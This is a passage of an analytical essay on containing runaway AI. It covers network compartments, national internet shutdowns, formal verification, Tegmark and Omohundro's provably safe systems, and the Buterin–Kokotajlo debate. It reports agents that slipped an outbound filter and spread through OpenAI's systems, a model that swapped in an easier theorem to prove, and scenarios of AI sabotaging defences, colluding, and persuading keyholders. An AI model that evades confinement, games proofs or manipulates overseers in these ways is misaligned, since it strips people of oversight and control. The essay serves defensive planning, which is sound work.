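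It is hard to tell how much separation limited the damage in July. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent soon found a way around it. OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its customers' data or its products, but this is weak evidence that the barriers around them are strong, because the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test and had no particular use for customer data. People who revoked credentials and disconnected systems may have limited the harm as much as any barrier did, and so may the agents' aims, since a system trying to spread or destroy would have used the same access differently.

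### The missing comparison

The most useful evidence would come from running the same agent on the same machines with and without internal barriers. Guan and colleagues tested a network without these barriers, and AISI tested one with them. But the two tests used different models, goals and measures of success, so nobody can work out the effect of the barriers by comparing the results.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calculates rather than measures how fast an infection grows between two kinds of AI agent that can infect each other. This growth rate corresponds to m in the threshold model. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, but together they reach 1.092. Isolating the agents and clearing out whatever keeps them infected reduces the rate to 0.381. In a simpler, invented example, each infected agent infects on average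 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.6 of the other, or 1.1 in all, so the spread grows. If the link between the two kinds is cut, each infects only 0.5 and the spread dies out. Matsuoka's inputs are also assumptions, so the result shows only that isolation could stop such a spread, not that it would.

Guan and colleagues' network would suit a proper experiment. Researchers could keep the 33 machines, the planted flaws and the worm, and compare four arrangements:

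| | No active defenders | Defenders who disconnect suspicious machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat network** | The original experiment | Effect of detection alone |
| **Six compartments with default-deny gateways** | Effect of separation alone | Effect of both together |

The gateways would have to let simulated staff send email, print and look up records throughout. Otherwise the researchers could get a perfect result by disconnecting everything. The worm should start in a randomly chosen compartment. Each run should continue until the spread stops, because this worm is so slow that a barrier that only delayed it would look like a complete success after seven days.

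If the worm breached no gateways and took the usual 62% of its starting compartment, it would end up on three or four machines instead of 20. A result close to 20 would mean that the barriers had almost no effect. The researchers should also measure m, which would indicate whether a larger network would survive.

Fifteen runs of each arrangement might not be enough. The original results were fairly consistent, at 20.4 machines plus or minus 3.2, but in a divided network the worm might stay in its first compartment in some runs and spread to most of the network in others. An average would hide this difference, so the researchers should publish the result of every run.

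The researchers should also do some runs that keep the gateways but use the same administrator password in every compartment. In the original network, the worm needed passwords from some machines to enter others, so dividing the network might help partly by keeping those passwords apart. If the worm spread as widely with a shared password as it did on the flat network, the benefit would have come more from separate passwords than from the gateways. The researchers should then repeat the whole experiment with a stronger model, because a gateway that stops a small model from 2025 may not stop one that can finish AISI's 32 steps.

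## What does separation cost, day to day and in an emergency?

People connect computers because it saves work. When a hospital links its scanners to its wards, a doctor can see an X-ray minutes after a radiographer takes it. Staff sign in once, one team patches every machine, and one system makes the backups. An intruder can use each of these links and shared systems to move from one machine to another. If the hospital blocks those routes by dividing its network, it loses the conveniences or has to pay for them separately in each part.

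### The daily bill

*CI Fortify* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate with its US counterpart CISA and other partners, is a guide to isolating the control systems of power grids, waterworks and similar services. According to the guide, these systems tend to share logins, storage, backups, virtual machine servers and a time source with office networks. A network that has to work alone needs its own version of each.

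Staff also have to maintain the copies in each compartment. Suppose a technician spends three hours a week patching and checking one compartment. Four compartments would take 12 hours a week, and a hundred would take 300, the work of about eight full-time staff. A central maintenance tool would cut the hours, but much of the saving would come from giving it access to every compartment, which separation is supposed to prevent. An intruder who captured the tool could bypass the gateways between compartments.

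How much separation slows a program depends heavily on the kind of barrier. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that the small virtual machines that run customers' code in its cloud start in about an eighth of a second and add less than 5 megabytes of memory each. In 2019, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured gVisor, a Google sandbox that places a second kernel between a program and the real one. Simple requests to the kernel took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary, weaker sandbox. Downloading large files took 2.8 times as long, and opening and closing files in one test took 216 times as long. Google has since made gVisor faster. Such a barrier only slightly slows a program that mostly calculates, but it can make a program that constantly opens small files unusable.

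For most organisations, interrupted work is probably a bigger problem than slower machines. If a clerk has to approve each of the scheduling agent's 500 daily bookings, and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals take nearly three hours a day, and the clerk will soon start approving bookings without reading them.

In a 2025 survey by Akamai, a company that sells software for dividing networks, about nine in ten organisations said they had some form of segmentation, but only about a third had divided their networks down to individual machines or applications. Some of this segmentation may be weak. One common and cheap method is the virtual network, in which the settings on shared switches keep two groups of machines apart. The Australian Signals Directorate rates such controls as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from ordinary ones and accepts them only as a stopgap.

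Spending more can still be worthwhile. Suppose internal barriers would have saved Maersk $200 million of its losses from NotPetya, and a company like Maersk can expect such an attack once in 20 years. The barriers are then worth $10 million a year to it. But annual budgets include the cost of duplicated servers and leave out the losses they prevent. Maersk's customers also bore losses that its managers had no reason to count.

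### Old methods and an entrenched base

Peterson and colleagues recommend methods that date mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and they think these would be adequate if society could rebuild its computers on them from scratch. It can't, because an industry worth trillions of dollars already depends on foundations that nobody can make secure. A new operating system may be safer, but a hospital can't use it if its records software won't run there.

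They also doubt that a disaster would change this. After a major breach, they expect organisations to put even more effort into the familiar methods, because managers regard these as best practice and the alternatives as too experimental for an emergency. The official response to recent threats partly fits this prediction. *CI Fortify* asks operators to put much stronger barriers around their existing systems, which is a real change, but it does not ask them to replace the software inside.

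As a remedy, Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A secure system starts inside the existing one, does useful work there without competing with it, and spreads until people can abandon the old system. They compare this to earthquake building codes, which require owners to reinforce unsafe houses when they next renovate, rather than demolish them all. Their example from computing is the personal computer. Mainframes seemed permanent because so much software depended on them, but personal computers developed alongside them, doing other jobs, and eventually displaced them.

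The analogy is imperfect because people bought personal computers to do new things, whereas the main benefit of a secure system is that it prevents something bad. Secure systems are more likely to replace existing ones if they also offer something else customers want. The projects that Peterson and colleagues considered promising in 2017 have roughly followed this pattern.

| Project | What it does | What has become of it |
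|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Adds capabilities to existing operating systems | Part of the FreeBSD operating system, but not of Linux |
| seL4 | Runs Linux in a compartment on a verified kernel | In aircraft and, since 2024, in production cars |
| Secure EcmaScript | Confines pieces of JavaScript, the language of web pages | A successor confines add-ons in MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Sandstorm, built on Cap'n Proto | Isolates each document in a web application | The company closed in 2017 and volunteers took over, but Cloudflare uses Cap'n Proto in its cloud service |
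| Monte | A programming language based on capabilities | Remained a small experiment |
| CHERI | Builds capabilities into the processor | Arm made a prototype, and smaller firms have announced chips for embedded devices |

Peterson and colleagues wrote that none of these had achieved widespread adoption. Nine years later, several are well established in niche markets, most successfully in products whose makers control all the software, such as cars. None has begun to displace Windows or Linux in ordinary offices. They still might, since the personal computer also took decades to spread, but it would be unwise to count on that happening before AI systems become much more capable.

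### Agents that need broad access

AI agents give people a reason to connect systems that were kept separate. An assistant that can read email, check a calendar, look up a customer and pay an invoice is useful because it saves a person from moving between four systems. If those systems were in separate compartments, giving the assistant access to all four connects them.

In the first example of a hundred compartments, a program had a 10% chance of crossing each gateway. Suppose the organisation adds one agent with a login to 30 of those compartments, and a hostile program in any of the 30 has a 10% chance of taking the agent over. Overall, the program takes over the agent in only about 6% of cases, but it then gets all 30 compartments at once and some of their neighbours, about 44 in total. The expected loss rises from two compartments to more than four, even though every original gateway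 is as strong as before.

Narrow permissions, or separate agents that exchange only fixed messages, would reduce this risk. These restrictions suit routine jobs such as booking appointments, but the organisation loses the open-ended help that vendors advertise, which may be why it bought the agent.

Agents also make it more disruptive to disconnect in an emergency. If the hospital's scheduling agent runs on a model in somebody else's data centre, the agent stops working when the hospital closes its outside connections. Staff then have to book appointments by telephone, and after a few years of relying on the agent, too few of them may know how.

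### Shutting down the internet

If separation is too burdensome to maintain every day, a government might hope to impose it only once a runaway system appears. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND research institute, examined the most drastic version of such an emergency response. He assumed that the system threatened catastrophe and had spread around the world, or soon would, and he looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, although he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy.

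One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt its routing. Networks constantly tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone operators withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and smaller networks could still connect to one another directly.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target for the US government. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in allied countries. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day. A program that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need to look them up.

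Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but that private lines and satellites would keep some of it moving. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country, and he considers it physically impossible in the time available.

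Vermeer is perhaps too quick to discount a partial internet shutdown, which could still disable a large model if it cut the links between the machines that share the work. It wouldn't disable copies that each fit on one machine. He stresses that somebody would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

Hospitals, banks, traffic systems, emergency services and armed forces rely on the network too. Vermeer expects massive economic damage and serious harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long, but doesn't quantify the harm.

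The other two options look no better. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The other is to release specialised AI programs to compete with the runaway system for computing power or to hunt it down. Vermeer finds this more promising but highly speculative, partly because a program given enough freedom to defeat the runaway system might itself escape control.

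He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against a system that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis is therefore essential. The first conclusion depends on his requirement that one country be able to take the measures quickly and alone. It gives no reason to doubt local barriers, and the second conclusion supports building them early.

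*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. In every exercise, the players wanted to shut down selected machines rather than everything. They thought the government's ability to do this was poor, and they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what else would fail if they disconnected them. Some proposed building physical off switches into robots and similar equipment. The exercises recorded opinions under pressure and didn't test any switch, but they did reveal real gaps in the players' knowledge.

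### Countries that have cut themselves off

Governments regularly shut down parts of the internet, though nobody has shut down the whole of it. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. The best-documented case is Iran, which cut itself off for over two weeks in January 2026 and then for 86 days from the beginning of March.

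Iran could do this because most of its international traffic passes through infrastructure that the state controls. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80–88% of the country's blocks of addresses stayed on the internet's routing map throughout, but equipment inside Iran discarded the data. Some networks remained reachable because their traffic went through foreign providers, bypassing the point where the state enforced the shutdown.

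The government had also prepared for years. During an earlier shutdown in June 2025, people could at first still reach domestic websites over a separate national network, according to Israel National News' *Iran restores mobile internet after two-week blackout amid clashes*. Iran's experience suggests that a country can disconnect from the global internet quickly if it has few international connections and a domestic network that works without them. A country with hundreds of independent international connections couldn't disconnect in an afternoon.

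Satellites are making it harder even for Iran to cut off the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports a deputy minister's remark that if Starlink terminals became common, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Cutting the electricity would stop a runaway AI on machines without backup power, but it would also stop hospitals' machines once their generators ran out of fuel.

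It is also hard to tell whether a shutdown is working. Observers of Iran's shutdown who watched only the routing map saw little change, because the addresses were still on it. After each restoration, one widely used scan counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdown, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to false replies from a device at the border. Defenders against a runaway AI would need several independent ways to check that a barrier was working, particularly if the AI could also forge replies.

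Estimates of the economic harm are shakier than they look. In Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026), the privacy researcher Simon Migliano puts the cost of the January restrictions at $37.4 million a day. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) gives a figure for the second shutdown that works out to the same daily amount:

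48 × $37.4 million ≈ $1.8 billion.

Both figures come from the same economic model, developed by the monitoring group NetBlocks, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Migliano used it to estimate Iran's losses for 2025 at $215 million. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* gives only about $83 million for all countries over the twelve months to about January 2026. The true financial cost may therefore be several times lower than the headlines suggest. Iran's communications minister said that outages cost the wider economy nearly ten times as much as they cost digital businesses, so shops and factories evidently suffer too.

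The risk of misuse is a bigger objection than the money. Tanzania's government cut the internet for five days around the October 2025 election, during a violent crackdown. Governments also shut down the internet for much less serious reasons. IT Brief New Zealand reports ten outages in Sudan in April 2026 that coincided with national exams. A government that built a national switch to stop a runaway AI could use it for all these purposes, and judging by past shutdowns, somebody would do so long before an AI escaped.

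People also try to get around shutdowns. Migliano reports that demand in Iran for VPNs, programs that disguise where traffic is going, rose by as much as 579%. During an AI emergency, frightened people looking for news of their families would probably try to get around a shutdown too, and each connection they reopened could also carry the AI's traffic.

Even a perfect national shutdown would leave everything inside the border connected. Iran's government wanted that because it was trying to cut its citizens off from the outside world while keeping banks and ministries working. Such a shutdown could keep a runaway AI already in the country from spreading abroad, but the AI would still be connected to systems used by 90 million people.

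### Gateways built to close

Planned local isolation avoids much of this harm because the operator decides beforehand what has to keep working. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to identify the few systems that a vital service can't do without, and the customers, such as hospitals and military bases, whose needs set the minimum level of service. The next steps are to record every connection to those systems, remove the dependencies and build points at which staff can disconnect. The agency defines isolation as being able to disconnect and carry on. This requires physical separation, which means sharing no active equipment with other networks.

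Staff don't have to disconnect everything at once. The guide gives an example for an imaginary electricity company, which would close its connections in five stages as the threat grew:

1. Stop people who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Disconnect the control systems from all office networks.
4. Disconnect the less important links to other control systems, including those of neighbouring companies.
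5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company has to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff instead decided after an alarm that the test could continue. With a written trigger, somebody would have had to justify continuing, though the alarm itself would have been no clearer.

Operators can also close cheap barriers on weak evidence. Suppose it costs the hospital $20,000 a day to isolate its scheduling compartment and book by telephone, and an intrusion that isolation would stop costs $2 million. Isolating for a day is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such an intrusion is above 1%, so the hospital can afford up to 99 false alarms for each real one. A government that cut off its country on a hundred separate days, only one of them for a real threat, would spend $3.7 billion at Iran's estimated daily rate. It would therefore wait until it was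 nearly certain, and by then the AI might have spread everywhere.

Such plans can fail when staff first use them. The Directorate recommends regular tests in which operators isolate all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss its dependence on another. It also recommends keeping the plan on paper, since the computer that stores it may be unreachable once a gateway is closed. None of this is compulsory in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that CISA's wider programme, also called CI Fortify, isn't binding, but the firm expects regulators and courts to refer to it after an incident.

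Some services can't isolate themselves physically. A water company with pumping stations across a region may have to rent lines from a telephone company. The Directorate advises treating those lines as hostile and encrypting everything that crosses them, using a separate device because the encryption built into industrial equipment isn't dependable enough. If the telephone company's service fails, the pumps still lose contact, so the water company also needs a way to run each station alone.

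Isolation becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Staff have to carry data in on memory sticks, and the machines that check the sticks for malicious software may stop receiving updates. The isolated systems miss security patches too. If missing patches raised the chance of crossing a gateway from 10% to 30%, a spread through the network of a hundred compartments could take off instead of dying out. Operators therefore need to bring in the patches and install them before reopening the gateways.

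## Would the defence hold against an adversary far more capable than its builders?

Every gateway has some chance of failing, and a system more capable than the engineers who built it would be better at finding a way through. It could also try much more often than a person could.

### Three hundred attempts

If each attempt to cross a gateway succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

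1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A gateway that stops 99 attempts in 100 sounds strong, but the chance that it fails at least once in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If an attacker needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of crossing the gateway, a person who tries once a day needs about ten months, while a program that tries once a minute needs five hours. If the defenders make the gateway a hundred times harder to cross, the program needs about 30,000 attempts for the same chance, which takes three weeks.

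Detection helps more than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice the intruder and remove it for good. The chance that it gets through before they catch it is then

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17,

however patient it is. But a more capable intruder would probably also be stealthier. If the defenders notice only one failure in 200, its chance rises to 67%.

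If formal verification shows that a kind of attack can't work, its chance of success stays at zero however many times an adversary tries it. A sound cipher has almost the same effect, because no feasible number of guesses is likely to find the key.

Engineers can be wrong about what a proof covers, but the chance of such a mistake doesn't grow with the number of attacks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a proof has a gap an intruder can exploit. If there is no gap, every attempt fails, so the intruder's chance of success is at most 5%, however many attempts it makes. The risk does grow with the number of proofs the defenders rely on. If a gap in any one of 20 separately verified components would let the intruder in, and each has an independent 5% chance of a gap, the chance of at least one gap is 64%.

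### Buterin's case for the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that computer security will eventually favour defenders. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a superintelligence gains control of the world and kills everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

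An AI that finds software flaws is most dangerous when only attackers have it. If developers have one too, they can run it on every new version of a program before release and see the flaws first. Buterin expects developers to eventually find every flaw this way. He also cites a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak support because the trend comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

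How well a developer can protect a program by using AI to find its flaws first depends on how similar that AI is to the attacker's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer's AI finds 90. If the attacker's AI has the same blind spots, it finds none of the remaining ten. If the attacker's AI is stronger and has an independent 50% chance of finding each of them, it is almost certain to find at least one (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999).

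Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to persist. Some arise because people's intentions are complicated and hard to state. Others will remain in unimportant software, whose developers will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an intruder can take over "the thing keeping us alive". The scenario imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write code without flaws that let an intruder take over, he argues, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a fair point about what these systems could do, but it doesn't show that they would write secure code for the people they meant to overthrow.

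In *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026), Buterin expects AI to write large amounts of careless code, which will run in sandboxes with only the permissions it needs. He expects a small, secure core to control everything else, and developers to use AI to prove the core correct and keep it small. In the hospital, the core would include the kernel, the gateway checks and the key store. The scheduling agent would stay outside it, so nobody would have to prove anything about the agent.

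The essay also claims that proofs can cover a whole system, including the places where two components meet. Schneier had called flaws at these points hard to fix because each system is secure on its own. People struggle to reason about so many interactions at once, but a program can check proofs that cover them.

### Hardware that refuses unproven programs

The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose argument about self-preservation came up earlier, go further. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. They want society to build on that limit. Applied to one of the hospital's scanners, their plan would work like this:

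1. An AI writes new software for the scanner, together with a proof that the radiation dose can never exceed a set limit. They call this proof-carrying code.
2. The scanner's chip checks the proof and refuses to run the software if the proof is missing or invalid. A chip that provably follows such a rule is provably compliant hardware.
3. Secure hardware allows a scan only if certain conditions hold, such as a valid signature from the radiology desk. This is a provable contract. It resembles a legal contract, except that the machine can't break it.
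4. A provable meta-contract sets the rules for changing the contract, for example by requiring a vote.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can mean searching an astronomical number of possibilities, but a checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, takes only 300 lines of code. The hospital would therefore have to trust the checker, which people would write themselves, rather than the AI that wrote the software.

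Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run AI, which would run only AI that had a proof of safety. Proving an AI safe is much harder because neural networks are too messy to verify. They hope other AI systems will be able to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary, provable code. The protected scanner doesn't depend on this step, so their plan for infrastructure could succeed even if the one for AI failed.

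"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title partly on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it cannot violate a safety rule, a proof of this exists. If there is no proof, there must be some way to violate the rule, and a capable enough adversary may find it. The reasoning is sound for an idealised machine. However, a proof can exist and still be too long for anybody to find, and a real machine may behave differently from its mathematical description.

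### Gaps that proofs leave

The second problem has already caused failures in verified software, and Buterin collects several examples. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a verified compiler, could produce invalid instructions because its description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. In November 2025 somebody reported that a partly verified cryptographic library could produce different signatures from the same input on different machines. The mistake was in a section without a completed proof.

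Specifications can also be wrong. The digital currency Zcash uses cryptographic proofs to show that each private transaction follows the rules. Bankless, a publication on cryptocurrency, describes a flaw in those rules that could have let someone create counterfeit coins. The proofs couldn't reveal the flaw because they confirmed only that transactions followed the rules. Zcash's developers have fixed the flaw but can't prove that nobody used it first.

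Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to write a specification requiring that no one can access a computer without valid credentials. But a computer could fully meet that specification and still let in the agents from the Hugging Face incident, because some of the credentials they used were genuine.

Hardware is even harder to secure. An intruder near a chip may be able to recover a key from tiny changes in the chip's power use. A proof that the chip resists such attacks has to assume what the intruder can measure, and a capable intruder may measure something else. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that erase their keys when sensors detect tampering, but they list proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack as an open problem. They also warn that an intruder could set off the sensors deliberately to disable the device. Losing a scanner this way would be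 inconvenient, but a patient on a ventilator could die.

AI is making proofs easier to produce, so these gaps are becoming a larger part of the problem. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, says that verification takes less effort than ever but asks how anyone can know whether what is proved matches reality. His first suggestion is to write programs in languages that a few pages can describe fully, so that people can compare the definitions with what they know. Buterin recommends stating the same intention in several ways and proving that the statements agree. This catches many mistakes, but he admits that ten versions of a program could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw.

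### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo (2025) objects to Buterin's assumption that defenders would have AI they could trust. In the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to people. The leading company wrongly believes it has succeeded, and Kokotajlo imagines it absorbing or crushing the rivals that might have built independent defences. Buterin wants people to have AI systems that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the leading one, but Kokotajlo replies that nobody would be there to supply them.

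The AI researcher Abram Demski argues that if the best AI systems all belong to one hostile coalition, those same systems will be developing the defensive technology. They could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. Having more AI companies might not help, because the companies would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that sabotage could expose the AI. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI against it. Davidson conceded that a company was unlikely to make this much effort.

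Kokotajlo thinks the AI could avoid suspicion by working conspicuously on many defences while neglecting the few that mattered. He compares it to OpenAI, which can neglect reforms that would limit its power because the public doesn't agree on which reforms are obviously needed. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, points out that OpenAI would respond if the government and most of civil society jointly pressed it, and that a company's staff have at least as much power over their AI as those groups have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts that staff united in their distrust could make a difference, but he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

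Davidson also doubted that several hostile AI systems would stay united, because one could inform on the others for a reward, and people can back their promises with legal institutions they are committed to upholding. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer enough. He also argued that once AI systems passed some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge which one was telling the truth. Davidson agreed that superintelligent systems would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, while people might not be.

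Proofs weaken Demski's objection in one important area. If an untrusted AI writes a gateway and proves that only one kind of question can pass through it, the hospital can check the proof whatever the AI's motives. Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that even this would fail, because a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what it had proved. The first danger seems manageable, since people can write several small checkers independently and run them all. The second is more serious, because somebody still has to read and understand the statement being proved. When Buterin once asked a model to prove a statement, it substituted a different one to make its work easier. The hospital also can't learn from a proof which defences the AI has chosen not to mention.

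Events in 2026 support both sides. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that GPT-5.5, a generally available model, was comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. So far, defenders have been able to get AI of similar strength soon after the leading developers, which Buterin's argument depends on. It is less clear that defenders can trust that AI, since OpenAI's own agents spread through the company's systems that summer.

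### Verifying essential systems in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will deploy defences early enough, whatever they are able to build. Commenting before he had read Buterin's essay, he repeated a question he had put to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. Some chatbot users had developed psychosis, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it: "Why was it not already built, beforehand?" He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

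Maersk's shelved plan to divide its network fits this pattern. One exception is the switch to post-quantum key exchange, which is well under way before anyone has the quantum computer it guards against. That change reached users through software updates and required almost nothing of them, whereas dividing a company's network disrupts everybody's work.

The best evidence from 2026 comes from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. According to Schneier, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in the browser and then fixed them. In a statement quoted by Buterin, Mozilla concluded that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The statement doesn't mention formal verification, so this improvement came from finding and fixing flaws without proving that none remained.

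Nobody yet knows how many more flaws a stronger model would find in the repaired version of Firefox, and each new version may add others. Firefox is also a favourable case, because it has a dedicated team of developers and regular updates. Schneier notes that many other systems can't be patched and that people neglect to patch many of those that can. Finding and exploiting a flaw also seems easier to him than finding and fixing one. He expects more danger in the short term, but he expects defenders who use AI to have the advantage later.

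Proof may be practical for a small core long before it is for a whole browser. Tegmark and Omohundro explain why dividing the work helps. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, a blind search has to consider about a trillion possibilities (2⁴⁰). If the problem splits into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each, the search has to consider only about two million (2 × 2²⁰). Real methods don't search blindly, but the example shows how separation can make verification easier, as well as limiting an intruder's reach. The benefit shrinks if the parts interact in complicated ways, because the proof then has to cover the interactions too.

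The tools for doing this on a large scale are still under development. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, sets out a plan for the company to build tests that measure the quality of AI-written proofs, then use AI to improve the verification tools, and only then apply them to critical systems. AI could greatly reduce the years of work that a proof like seL4's takes, but engineers would still have to agree on the specifications and get the verified systems installed.

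### Persuading the people in charge

A system that can't break a barrier may be able to persuade someone to remove it. Buterin takes this into account in his three conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities who aren't puppets of the hostile AI must control physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

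Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that checks the information they get from other systems. As an early example, he mentions a Taiwanese app that scans messages for scams and rumours on the user's own phone. Since it would take too long to equip everyone, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers. Kokotajlo again objects that in his scenario nobody has a trustworthy AI to give them.

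Tegmark and Omohundro instead want to reduce what any small group of people can authorise, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. A provable contract would block a dangerous request however convincing the sender. But a hospital needs exceptions in emergencies. Someone also has to be able to change a contract that turns out to be wrong, and the people who vote on the change would be obvious targets for persuasion.

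Requiring several people to agree helps only up to a point. A 3-of-5 scheme works well when each keyholder is hard to persuade, but an intruder with a 50% chance of persuading each one also has a 50% chance of getting three approvals. If the chance for each is 90%, the intruder succeeds 99% of the time, more often than if it had to persuade only one person. Requiring all five approvals would reduce this to 59% but cause many more delays.

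An AI might not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent hides a harmful request among its bookings 500 times a day, and the clerk wrongly approves one in a thousand. The chance of at least one mistake reaches 95% in six days. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm in June 2026, and no account suggests that an AI talked them into it. Technical barriers still matter if people can be persuaded, because they determine how many people an intruder has to convince and how much it gets from each one.

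### What delay is worth

Alexey Turchin accepts that confinement will eventually fail and asks how long it can be useful. His *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) models confinement on nuclear power plants, which use several levels of protection against a runaway reaction. For AI, the levels are a design that fails safely, monitoring that stops the system when it turns against its owners or starts improving itself, isolation from the outside world, and measures to stop it after an escape.

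Turchin counts about 30 separate measures and supposes that each is 90% likely to fail. If they are independent, the chance that they all fail is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042.

Thirty weak measures would thus hold about 96% of the time. But if a more capable system defeats each measure 99% of the time, the chance that they all fail is 74%. The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, which is doubtful because one administrator may be able to switch off many of them. And if the 4.2% chance of failure applies to each attempt, the AI has an even chance of escaping within 16 independent attempts.

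Turchin would limit how often people use a powerful AI. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand uses have about a 90% chance of passing safely. He guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and controllable, and that one equal to more than a thousand could break most of the defences. He doesn't expect confinement to hold a superintelligence or a system spread over many machines. He would use confinement to stop a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent. His model therefore doesn't apply to a runaway networked intelligence.

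Delay would still be valuable on either side's view. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30, because society would have more time to prepare. Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology, but he fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months may not matter much, because rolling out physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years.

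Davidson's point applies best to an AI that needs factories or robots. NotPetya was disabling Maersk's computers around the world within minutes, and a faster attacker would leave even less time to respond. A secure network also wouldn't be enough against an AI with physical forces. Kokotajlo observes that even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat the AI's army of robots and drones.

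Confinement can also lose defenders some of the time it gains them. Turchin warns that a project that confines its AI may fall behind less careful rivals, and that owners who feel protected may run more dangerous experiments. The benefit also depends on what defenders can repair while the barriers hold. If a gateway holds for an extra month, Mozilla can fix Firefox in that time. But a hospital that isn't allowed to patch a scanner will still have the same flaw at the end of the month, and needs the gateway to hold until it can replace the machine.
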